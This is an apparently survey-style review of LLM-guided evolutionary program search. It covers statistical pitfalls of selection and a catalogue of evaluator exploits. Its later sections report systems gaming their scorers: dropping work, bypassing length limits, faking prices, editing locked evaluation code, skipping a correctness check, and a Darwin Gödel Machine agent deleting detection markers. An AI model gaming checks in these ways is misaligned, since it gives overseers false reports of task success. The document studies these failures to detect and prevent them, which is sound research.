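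No design was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest candidate was a small change that picks the parent at random from the whole history 20% of the time. Its p-value was 0.023, which would usually count as significant, but it rose to 0.68 after correcting for the number of designs tested. The complete OpenEvolve-style design did worst. With only five runs per design and a strict correction, the study could easily have missed modest improvements, so it doesn't show that all designs are equally good.

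Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score at the halfway point was a good predictor of its final rank among runs. Instead of completing five runs, they simulated using the same budget to start twelve with different designs, keeping the best five after the first quarter, the best two after the second and the best one after the third. The average final score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete baseline runs. This method adds selection between runs to the selection within them. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) found that the best balance between depth and breadth depends on the task, and improved results by moving effort between runs as they progressed.

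### Why tasks and models differ

Oved and colleagues explain their results by how many steps it takes to reach a good solution. On Heilbronn, editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other four tasks, a program that gpt-5-mini writes from scratch is nearly as good and much cheaper.

Adding compute to the multilevel-splitting calculation shows how the compute used per edit interacts with path length. Suppose the model makes each needed improvement with probability p, whether it is editing a program or writing a new one, but each edit uses as much compute as six independent samples. The table gives the expected compute needed for success, in units of one independent sample.

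| Improvements needed | Sampling, p = 0.1 | Loop, p = 0.1 | Sampling, p = 0.3 | Loop, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 11 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 | 37 | 60 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 360 | 1,372 | 120 |

With the weaker model, the loop is already more efficient than sampling when the task needs three improvements. With the stronger model, it becomes more efficient only when the task needs more than three. This would explain the results on the systems tasks if gemini-2.5-flash is less likely than gpt-5-mini to write a good program from scratch, though the study didn't test this.

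Feedback and sampling can tie for two different reasons. On the uncertainty inequality, every method reached the same bound, probably because the original formulation allowed nothing better. In the Hill Sampling experiments on sets, better solutions existed, but neither editing the original program nor editing the best one led to them. When sampling levels off, it is therefore still worth trying to edit a good program before concluding that feedback adds nothing.

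A model has to be able to improve the programs it is shown to gain from feedback, so a weaker model does not always gain more. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the baseline loop averaged 24.5% on Heilbronn with a 3-billion-parameter model and 91% with a 20-billion-parameter one, although the larger model wrote only a fifth as many programs. Georgiev and colleagues also found that a more capable model often reached better scores in fewer steps than a much cheaper one. Feedback probably helps most when a model can usually recognise and fix individual weaknesses in a program but rarely avoids them all on the first attempt.

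### Which models improve on their parents

Skill at editing is partly separate from skill at answering. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same search loop with 15 models on 8 tasks, from planning delivery-style routes to discovering equations. Some candidates were programs, and others were routes or written prompts. On each task, every model started from the same population and wrote ten new candidates in each of 30 generations. The researchers ran every search twice.

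Each model's starting ability, measured by the best of twelve direct attempts, predicted its final score fairly well, but models with nearly the same starting ability often ended with very different scores. On a 60-city route problem, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B started at a similar level. Gemini kept improving and concentrated on an increasingly narrow range of solutions, while Mistral kept proposing quite different routes that were no better.

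How often a search improved its best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as starting ability did. This comparison is somewhat circular, because a search that starts from a shared population can only finish high by improving its best score. A more useful measure is how often a new candidate beats the parents in its prompt. Starting ability and edit size together explained 20% of the variation, and Zhang and colleagues raised this to 37% by adding that measure. The candidates' novelty did not predict the final score.

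They also ran an experiment in which a model that was worse at improving parents, but about as good as the main model at direct attempts, wrote some of the candidates in each generation. Results on the route problem and a bin-packing task got steadily worse as it wrote a larger share of the candidates, while the effect on a prompt-writing task was weaker. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the ability to improve a parent, but it is better evidence than the correlations. Most of the models studied date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ less from one another.

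This ability is close to what the breeder's equation calls heritability, and without it, selecting better parents achieves very little.

### AlphaEvolve's ablation

AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers when its developers removed evolution. Other experiments, in which independent sampling did nearly as well as evolution, used different tasks, models and controls, so the results may not conflict.

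Matrix multiplication seems to require a long path of edits. A model is very unlikely to get all 15 edits behind the 48-multiplication scheme right in one fresh sample, so making samples six times cheaper would hardly help. AlphaEvolve's control also included the initial program in every prompt, so its candidates probably didn't have the full price advantage that Oved and colleagues measured for samples generated from the task description alone.

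The kissing number results are harder to reconcile. On a $20 budget in 11 dimensions, independent sampling and the sequential baseline both reached 438 spheres, while ShinkaEvolve reached only 402. Gideoni and colleagues had expected feedback to help, because models tend to write out a set of spheres directly instead of extending a known arrangement. AlphaEvolve's 593 may have depended on a larger budget, better starting knowledge or a different way of setting up the search. Its ablation shows that evolution helped within that set-up, but ShinkaEvolve's result suggests that adding a feedback loop to the same problem is not enough to reproduce the benefit.

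## How the score and the goal come apart as selection continues

The comparisons so far measured how much a loop raises the score, but even an evaluator without bugs can lead a search away from its goal. Its scores can be noisy, meaning that the same candidate would score differently on another set of test examples. They can also be biased, meaning that they reward something other than the goal. More test examples reduce noise but not bias. The size of a cap set has neither problem. The measured accuracy of a classifier always has some noise, and the depot's count of parcels is biased against heavy ones.

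### The optimizer's curse

The winner of a noisy comparison tends to be lucky, so its score overstates its quality even if every candidate's score is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, express the overstatement in terms close to the breeder's equation. Suppose the true quality of the candidates has standard deviation s and the noise in their scores has standard deviation e. The scores then have a spread of σ = √(s² + e²), and a fraction r = s²/σ² of their variance is real. If κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard bell curve, then on average:

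- the winner's score is σκ above the average candidate's score
- its true quality is rσκ above the average
- the difference, (1 − r)σκ, is luck.

If s and e are both one point, the best of 4 candidates scores 1.5 points above average but is only 0.7 points better. The best of 100 scores 3.5 points above average and is 1.8 points better. With noise of this kind, about half of the apparent gain is not real, but choosing from more candidates still produces a better winner.

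Repeated selection can lower a program's true performance when most edits are harmful. Suppose every edit lowers true performance by one point, each generation has four edits, and the noise in each comparison with the parent has a standard deviation of two points. If the evaluator uses fresh test examples every time, 77% of generations will contain at least one edit that looks like an improvement. A loop that keeps the best-looking edit in each of those generations would lose about 15 points over 20 generations, while its log would show a gain at every change. With sixteen times as many test examples, the noise would fall to half a point and the loss to less than two points.

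Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that harmful edits are common. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and checked the rewrites on 600 examples that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. The loop selects instructions in the same way as it selects programs, but these percentages may not apply to program search.

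In a later pre-registered study, each loop reused one set of test examples throughout. With 16 examples, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out data. With 256 examples, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Larger sets also led to larger real gains on question classification, but not on school mathematics problems, so a badly inflated score did not always mean less progress.

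Reuse also had a partly self-limiting effect because, as in Hill Sampling, later candidates have to beat a lucky parent's inflated score. With 16 examples, changes accepted against such a parent overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh examples. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It prevents some false improvements but may also block real ones, and their data do not show how often it blocks real ones.

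Evaluating a search's best program again can correct the reported score, but not the choices the search has already made. Oved and colleagues did this for each run in the transaction-ordering task because the evaluator draws one random workload for each program. The repeated experiments in The AI Scientist-v2 also correct only the reported result.

### What reuse can do in the worst case

The optimizer's curse arises even if all the candidates are written before anyone sees a score. A search loop adds a second problem, adaptive reuse, because it uses scores on a dataset to write new candidates and then judges those candidates on the same data.

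For k candidates that exist before anyone draws the m test examples, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on scores between 0 and 1:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²m).

Because the probability falls steeply as ε increases, the error grows only like √(log k / m) for k candidates and m test examples. This bound fails under adaptive reuse because each candidate may depend on the test examples through earlier scores. Without safeguards, the error can then grow like √(k / m) in the worst case. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues study how to restore guarantees against this growth in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

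With k = 100 candidates and m = 10,000 test examples, √(log k / m) is about 0.02, or 0.015 if the denominator is 2m, as in the bound. The adaptive figure, √(k / m), is 0.1. Both leave out other constants, but the difference grows quickly with k.

An example shows where the square root of k comes from. Suppose k programs answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a percentage point. We then reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and have all k programs vote on each question. Each program's answers are now right slightly more than half the time on this test, and the vote adds up those small advantages.

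| Random programs scored | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

The vote would be right half the time on new questions. Building it didn't require access to the correct answers, because the scores contained enough information about them.

A language model is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a research agent that trains many classifiers and weights them by validation score does something similar on a small scale. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the theory directly to program search, with the search loop in the role of the analyst who keeps reusing the data.

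### How the Ladder limits the leak

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where participants can submit many times and see a score each time. It handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the new submission on the test data.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, round the new score to a multiple of the margin and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

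The voting trick fails almost completely against this rule. With a margin of two percentage points, hardly any random program would beat the first one by enough to change the published score, so the attacker would never learn which programs were slightly above 50% and which were slightly below.

The general proof works by counting the possible histories of published scores. With a margin of 0.01, the published score can improve only about a hundred times. The timing and values of those improvements determine the whole history, which limits the number of possible histories. If the participant's random choices are held fixed, each history leads to one particular next submission. Every possible submission is then on a long but finite list that was fixed before anyone drew the test data, so the bound for fixed candidates applies to that list.

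For k submissions scored on m examples, the Ladder's error bound grows like the cube root of log(km)/m. Ignoring constants, the bound for 100 submissions and 10,000 examples is 0.11, no better than the 0.1 for an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder matters most in long searches, because with 10,000 submissions its bound is only 0.12, while the ordinary leaderboard's bound is 1 and so gives no guarantee.

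*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when participants pool what they learn, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Forty runs that exchange programs would presumably count as forty accounts. Forty separate runs should be much less of a problem, since choosing the best of them at the end adds only a term of log 40.

### Human researchers overfitted surprisingly little

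These are worst cases. When Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the ordinary leaderboard had overfitted so little that the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking.

Larger studies found much the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, probably because the new images were slightly harder. Overfitting is a less likely cause because gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

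Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful strategies usually consist of a few familiar choices, such as a standard architecture and a well-known optimiser. A strategy with such a short description cannot contain much information about one particular test set. They tested this with Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling:

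- After an agent had searched with full access to its scores, another model summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent with only this summary and the training data largely reproduced the result.
- In other searches, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, a one-bit version of the Ladder. It did as well as agents that saw the numbers, or better.

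Under the one-bit rule, a search with 50 candidates, 7 improvements and 5,000 validation examples has an error of at most 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

This is good evidence that automated search can resemble human research, but the two can also differ. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 intermediate results were more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. Those gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries.

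The amount of test data probably explains most of the difference from Hu and Tang's results. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points on 16 examples and 0.7 points on 5,000. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples on every task. With that much data, an agent would need a great many attempts, or would have to attack the test set directly, before luck outweighed real improvement. Searches that score candidates on a few dozen examples to save time are much closer to Hu and Tang's.

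### Research agents on MLE-bench

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how far validation scores mislead agents that compete on Kaggle tasks. They separated each agent into two parts:

- Operators produce new experiments. Besides AIDE's drafting, debugging and improving, they include combining two experiments and a memory rule that decides which earlier attempts to mention in the prompt.
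- The search policy decides which experiment to work on next. The researchers compared AIDE's greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search and an evolving population.

The agents worked on 22 competitions for 24 hours each, with one GPU and, in most experiments, the DeepSeek-R1 model. The usual score came from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this for each fifth. Each experiment's own code calculated its score.

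With AIDE's operators, neither changing the search policy nor removing AIDE's memory of earlier attempts made much difference to the medal rate. The researchers then wrote new operators, which prompt the model for more complex ideas as a node gains children. The prompts for drafting and improving describe only experiments with the same parent, to encourage variety. The debugging prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that the model doesn't undo them. The new operators also encourage the model to reason at greater length.

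With the greedy policy unchanged, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding tree search raised it to about 47%. The computing environment had a larger effect than either. The same AIDE agent with o1-preview reached 45.9% on the researchers' own infrastructure, up from a reported 35.2%. *FML-bench* (2026) later found that tree search also added little on 18 research tasks, where a simple greedy hill-climber nearly matched the best tree-searching agent.

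The choice between validation and test scores mattered more than the choice of search policy. During AIDE's 24 hours, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure how much relying on validation scores lowered the medal rate, the researchers let the agents use test scores, which a real competitor never has. The table shows how many percentage points the medal rate rose when the agents used test scores both to search and to choose the final submission.

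| Agent | Gain from using test scores |
|---|---|
| AIDE | 16.6 |
| New operators, greedy | 15.0 |
| New operators, evolving population | 12.4 |
| New operators, tree search | 9.4 |

Using test scores only for the final choice added 9 to 13 points. This closed the whole gap for tree search and the evolving population, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents, so most of the loss came from the final choice. The searches had found better experiments than the ones they submitted, but the submitted ones ranked higher on validation. The greedy agents probably also lost some performance during the search because they worked only on the leading experiment at any given time.

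These gains overstate what a better selection rule could achieve. Picking the experiment with the highest test score and then reporting that score is another case of the optimizer's curse, because the score partly reflects luck on the test data. The same bias affects the gain of about 10 points from submitting the top three experiments by validation score and counting the best one.

In 90-hour runs, the tree-searching agent improved until about hour 50 and then got worse. The greedy agent with the new operators reached a medal rate of about 53% before it also declined. Both agents' validation scores kept rising while their performance fell.

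### Was it overfitting or noise?

Toledo and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting. In *AIRA2*, a follow-up from an overlapping team, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue that it came from inconsistent scoring instead.

When each experiment uses its own data split, as in AIDE, a long search has more chances of including an unusually easy split. If all experiments share one split, some of that luck cancels out when the agent compares their scores.

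AIRA2 fixes the data split before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores their experiments on another 10%, whose labels the agents can't see, and the final choice uses the last 10%. AIRA2 measures performance by percentile rank among the human competitors on 30 Kaggle tasks.

| Version of AIRA2 | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
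| Consistent scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own experiments | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Consistent scoring, but no evolution | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With consistent scoring, performance rose throughout the 72 hours. The benefit is large whether we use the 13.0 and 18.4 points stated in the paper's text or the 15.0 and 19.7 implied by its table.

One comparison tests directly for overfitting to the search data. If the agents had overfit the 10% that guided the search, choosing the final experiment with the untouched 10% should have worked clearly better. The difference was marginal, and test performance rose steadily whichever 10% was used. This is fairly convincing evidence against serious overfitting to a fixed dataset over 72 hours, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that it could still become a problem with more computing time.

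It is less clear that noise alone caused the earlier decline. AIRA2's protocol fixes the split, hides the labels and takes scoring away from the agents all at once, so it also removes faulty scoring code and any chance for an agent to inflate its own scores. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores on every split, and no sound experiment could then rank first. An experiment that fixed the split but left scoring to the agents would help separate these causes.

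The last row of the table compares AIRA2 with agents that start from scratch on every attempt and submit their best one. After 72 hours, AIRA2's evolutionary search was almost 11 points ahead on test data that the search never used. Repeated selection can therefore make progress toward the goal as well as raise the score when the score is dependable.

### When more data does not help

Measuring bias requires a different kind of experiment, because a biased evaluator makes the same errors on new data. The best-known measurements come from research on training chat models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. A large reward model replaced the human judges and labeled the training data for smaller ones. The researchers then selected answers by a small model's score and tracked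 the large model's score as a stand-in for the goal.

The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two simple formulas fitted the change in the large model's score:

- for best-of-n, d × (α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β log d).

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the small model's errors outweigh that benefit. Each method has its own values of α and β, and larger reward models generally allowed more progress before the decline.

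Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Progress peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. All of the progress is gone at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. In this example, best-of-n needs so many draws to move far from the original model that it would not reach the point where all progress is lost.

A loop has no such protection. Fourteen rounds of 512 edits have a ceiling of at least 73 nats, far beyond the point where progress reaches zero in the example. But putting 73 nats into the best-of-n formula would not give a sound prediction of disaster, because Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence does not compare methods fairly. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of progress, and a model can change a lot in ways that affect neither score. In a program search, keeping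 the same incumbent also adds nats without further affecting the goal.

Coste and colleagues (2023) later largely prevented the decline under best-of-n by combining several reward models and favouring answers that scored well on all of them. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Both results concern chat models, so they do not show where the peak would lie for programs.

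### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the error distribution can matter more than the average size of the errors. If a candidate's quality and the error in its score are independent and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has a true quality about 2.7 points above average. Selection still finds a better candidate in this case, although the score overstates how good it is.

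Now suppose that errors larger than x occur with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. This distribution has a heavy tail: very large errors are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. Among 10,000 draws, the largest error is typically around 100, while the best true quality is only about 3.9. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, and its true quality averages only 0.03 above an ordinary draw. With a million draws, the winning score is about ten times higher, but the average true advantage falls to 0.003. Choosing among just ten candidates would improve true quality more, because the errors in so small a sample are about as large as the real differences.

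*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. If the errors in the score have heavy tails, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while making no progress on the goal and staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, stronger optimisation continues to help. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light tails.

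Evaluators that run code may well be worse in this respect. A reward model's output usually varies smoothly, but a small mistake in a program can turn a mediocre score into a perfect one, as the bug in AIRA2's experiments did. The search loop then passes the mistake on to later candidates. In the extreme case, programs cheat the evaluator outright.

### Measuring the curve for program search

The closest counterparts to Gao and colleagues' curves in this field plot scores against time. Toledo and colleagues tracked validation and test results over 90 hours. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports held-out scores at successive points in four evolutionary runs that improve agent programs. It defines overfitting as the score rising during the search while the held-out score falls. To prevent this, each iteration tests the programs on a fresh random fifth of the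 training pool. The paper treats overfitting to the pool as the default outcome for any optimiser in its setting.

Neither study measures KL divergence, so their curves can't be used to compare the damage done by a loop and by best-of-n for the same amount of selection. Both studies also compare two sets of data under the same metric, which can detect noise and overfitting but not a bias in the metric, because that bias affects both sets equally. Producing a curve like Gao and colleagues' would require a second, more trustworthy evaluator that is not used in the search. At the depot, testing the evolved program on tomorrow's forty parcels would confirm that it loads more of them than its rivals, but the parcels would have to be weighed to reveal that it keeps leaving the heavy ones behind.

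## How programs that exploit the evaluator arise and spread

A noisy or biased evaluator can still favour programs that do the task. Exploits depend on cruder faults, and researchers have described enough cases to group exploits by what the evaluator failed to do.

### Incomplete work

The scheduler that ran one transaction and skipped the other 99 did the same on all three of its test workloads. In their October audit, Oved and colleagues count 3 transactions placed out of 300, for a score about five times the baseline. The scoring formula in their September study explains the jump:

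score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

The makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. The best complete schedule took 227 time units and scored 4,386, while a schedule with only three transactions took 46 units and scored 21,277. An empty schedule would have scored a million by this formula, so something else presumably stopped the search from dropping the last three transactions, perhaps an error on empty lists.

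Oved and colleagues also found a subtler version. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads. Its score of 4,973 was 13% above that of the best complete schedule. People are less likely to inspect the code after a 13% gain than after a fivefold jump, because the smaller gain looks like an ordinary good result.

The same gap appears in other scheduling and routing tasks. On Cloudcast, a data-copying task, the search should change only the function that finds routes. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a program that left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

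On PRISM, which places language models on GPUs, some programs in the October audit served only 2% of requests. The score is the fraction of requests served, which can't exceed 1, plus a term that rises as memory pressure on the busiest GPU falls. Typical scores are around 26, so a program that drops nearly every request loses less than one point and may easily regain it through the lighter load.

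### Limits that the evaluator did not enforce

When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) present CacheCraft, a method that uses OpenEvolve to search for rules that discard most of the cache without spoiling the model's answers. The score was the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks.

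In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, so discarding 88% of the cache seemed to have almost no effect on the score. The researchers were suspicious, checked which tokens the two programs kept, and found that both had kept all of them.

The original code put the k most important tokens at the end of a list, then used the slice `[-k:]` to keep only those. An edit removed the slice, so the function returned the whole list. The evaluator never checked the list's length.

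With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' own best rule. The first ranked tokens much better than the second, but the exploit had hidden the difference. Once a program keeps every token, its ranking no longer affects the score, so selection can neither improve the ranking nor stop later edits from damaging it.

Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator by requiring each program to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. The evaluator now rejects any program that breaks this requirement, however accurate it is. Some programs keep or discard tokens in blocks, so they can't match the limit exactly. For those, the evaluator requires only unique, valid positions, at least one of them, and the same number for every prompt in a batch. As printed, this looser check would still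 accept a program that keeps every token, unless the code that selects the blocks also enforces the limit.

A search can also remove a limit. Cheng and colleagues let OpenEvolve rewrite the whole file on the GPU placement task, and one program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Looking up the limit then caused an error, but the program caught the error and continued without a memory limit.

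### Prices supplied by the program

The reported cost of a complete solution can still be wrong. The Cloudcast evaluator calculates the price of a plan from network data that the program submits, when it should use the data in the task. In the October audit, two of the 113 best programs that Oved and colleagues could rerun delivered all the data, but the evaluator calculated only a fraction of the true price.

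Running such a program again reproduces the false price. The researchers could detect the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One of the two programs was EvoX's best on this task, and removing it reduced EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

A program could come to exploit the evaluator by accident. Route planners often work on a copy of the network and discount links already in use, to encourage sharing. If the program submits that copy along with its plan, the evaluator's price for the plan will include the discounts.

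### Balanced loads with most experts missing

Some large language models divide their work among many smaller networks, called experts, which run on different GPUs. If heavily used experts share a GPU, that GPU becomes a bottleneck. Cheng and colleagues searched for programs that copy and place experts so that every GPU gets a similar load. They measured balance as the average load divided by the highest load, which equals 1 when all GPUs are equally loaded.

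One program achieved a high balance score by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. The balance measure is a ratio that stays the same if every GPU's load falls by the same factor, so it doesn't show that most of the work is missing. The program's speed counted for half of the total score, and handling fewer experts probably improved that too. The researchers fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

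This gap is harder to anticipate than a missing transaction count. Balance is a sensible measure as long as the program places all the experts, and someone writing the evaluator might not think of a program that leaves some out.

### Numerical error

Mathematical evaluators can be exploited because the computer usually checks their exact rules only approximately. Georgiev and colleagues had this problem with conditions such as positivity, which their evaluators checked only at selected points. For instance, the function cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them. An evaluator that checked only whole numbers would accept it as positive.

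Programs can also exploit an evaluator's tolerance for rounding error. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. A computer can't compare most distances exactly, so the first evaluator accepted distances that were nearly equal. A blog post on these experiments, reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, gives this problem as an example of AlphaEvolve being "extremely good at locating" exploits.

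An evaluator that accepts nearly equal distances in place of equal ones can be exploited. If it accepts any difference below a billionth, a program can place four vertices within a ten-billionth of one another, and another four equally close together one unit away. Each vertex then has four others at a distance of almost exactly 1, so all eight pass. If each group lies on a slight outward curve, the shape is also convex, but it does not help answer the real question. Georgiev and colleagues redesigned the score so that moving points very close together or very far apart no longer helped.

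### Edits to the code that does the measuring

In the cases described so far, the evaluator worked as written. A candidate can also change the measurement itself if its code runs alongside the evaluator's code or can access it.

After finding the missing slice, Poudel and colleagues placed the token-selection function outside the markers that show which code the search may edit, then ran the search for 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 using the same three signals as the researchers' own best rule, which scored 91.2. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The slice was missing again, this time from the function that was meant to be locked, because OpenEvolve had applied the edit without checking whether it fell inside the markers.

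Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the model rewrote whole files. They recommend small edits, partly because these leave code outside the markers unchanged. The CacheCraft run used small edits in OpenEvolve, but the locked code changed anyway. Small edits protect that code reliably only if the software rejects any edit outside the markers. Poudel and colleagues estimate that adding such a check to OpenEvolve would take about ten lines of code.

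Programs in other searches have interfered with measurement in different ways. In Cheng and colleagues' task of improving teams of AI agents, some candidates bypassed a stage of the evaluation. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer (2025) evolved low-level GPU code and scored it for speed if its output was correct. Outside programmers could not reproduce some of the large speed-ups, and the company acknowledged that some programs had exploited the evaluation code's handling of memory to avoid the correctness check.

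In work on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), developers tried to reduce how often its coding agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on, without solving the problem.

### How one exploit takes over a run

An exploit can spread after appearing in only one program. If that program gets the top score, the search is more likely to choose it as a parent, and its descendants inherit the exploit unless an edit breaks it.

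Suppose a population of 40 programs contains one exploit that scores five times as high as each of the others. In every generation, the system picks 40 parents in proportion to score, the model edits each of them once, and the edited programs replace the old population. An edit leaves the exploit working 80% of the time. If the exploit's current share of the population is x, its share in the next generation is on average

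0.8 × 5x / (1 + 4x).

The table applies this formula starting from one program in 40. It also shows results for a milder rule that picks 70% of parents at random and 30% by score, and for a genuine improvement of 5% that is just as easy to break as the exploit.

| Generation | Exploit, parents picked by score | Exploit, 70% picked at random | Honest 5% improvement, picked by score |
|---|---|---|---|
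| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 7% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 52% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 75% | 36% | 0.4% |

While a variant is still rare and the search picks parents by score, the variant spreads if its score advantage multiplied by its chance of surviving an edit is greater than 1. For the exploit that product is 4, so it would spread even if almost four edits in five broke it. The honest improvement, a gain of 5%, would have to survive more than 95% of edits to spread. Real systems avoid this problem because they also keep their best programs from earlier generations, but the honest improvement would still spread far more slowly than the exploit.

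Exploits may also survive edits unusually well, whereas a highly tuned program that solves the intended task is much easier to break. A program that schedules only one transaction has no ordering to get wrong, and a program that keeps the whole cache works however badly it ranks tokens.

How quickly an exploit spreads depends on how the system chooses parents. FunSearch's exponential weighting would give an exploit with a large lead in score nearly every prompt on its island. ShinkaEvolve's weighting limits the advantage from score to roughly a factor of two, so an exploit would need to survive about half of all edits to spread from a single copy. Its penalty for programs with many offspring would make spreading harder still.

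In the worst transaction-scheduling run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all contained the same exploit, and that over a third of all candidates matched its score. The milder rule in the table is close to that of AdaEvolve, which produced the single-transaction schedulers. The rule's figure of 36% after ten generations matches the real run well, but this is partly luck because 80% was only a guess at how often the exploit survives.

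The 69 programs were distinct, so removing exact copies from the database would not have helped. A filter for similar code might have rejected some, but very different programs can skip the same transactions.

An exploit can also spread to programs that don't descend from it. OpenEvolve's prompts in the CacheCraft experiments contained a parent and three to five other stored programs. If a quarter of the stored programs are exploits and the system picks four at random, 68% of prompts will include at least one. The model may then copy the exploit into its revision of a parent that lacked it. The percentage would be higher if the system favoured high-scoring programs when picking the four.

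By this stage the search has stopped making progress on the task. On transaction scheduling, a legitimate program scoring 4,400 can't compete with an exploit scoring 21,277, even if it is the best legitimate schedule so far. The CacheCraft run lost its best legitimate program in the same way, and the researchers recovered it only by going back through the run's history.

### Rare in single runs, common among winners

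The October audit measured how often a run ended with an exploit as its best program. Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and checked directly whether they had done the work. To save time, they went through each run in order and tested a candidate only if it scored higher than the best program that had already passed. This took about six tests per run, compared with the 200 needed to test every candidate. For PRISM, the logs already contained the necessary figures.

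| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

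On most of these tasks, someone who ran a single search would probably not see an exploit. PRISM is the exception, with exploits appearing in 18% of runs. Oved and colleagues excluded those programs from their main results by checking the fraction of requests served.

A result of zero in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, so the count alone does not show that the two mathematical tasks differ from transaction scheduling. The evaluators for the mathematical tasks check the finished answer, which is a better reason to trust those tasks. For example, the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any answer that doesn't place every point inside the triangle.

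People often run a search many times and keep the best result, which makes a rare exploit much more likely to be selected. If each run has a 2.5% chance of producing an exploit that outscores everything else, the chance that at least one appears is 7% in three runs, 22% in ten and 64% in forty. At PRISM's rate of 22 in 120, the chance is 46% in three runs and 87% in ten.

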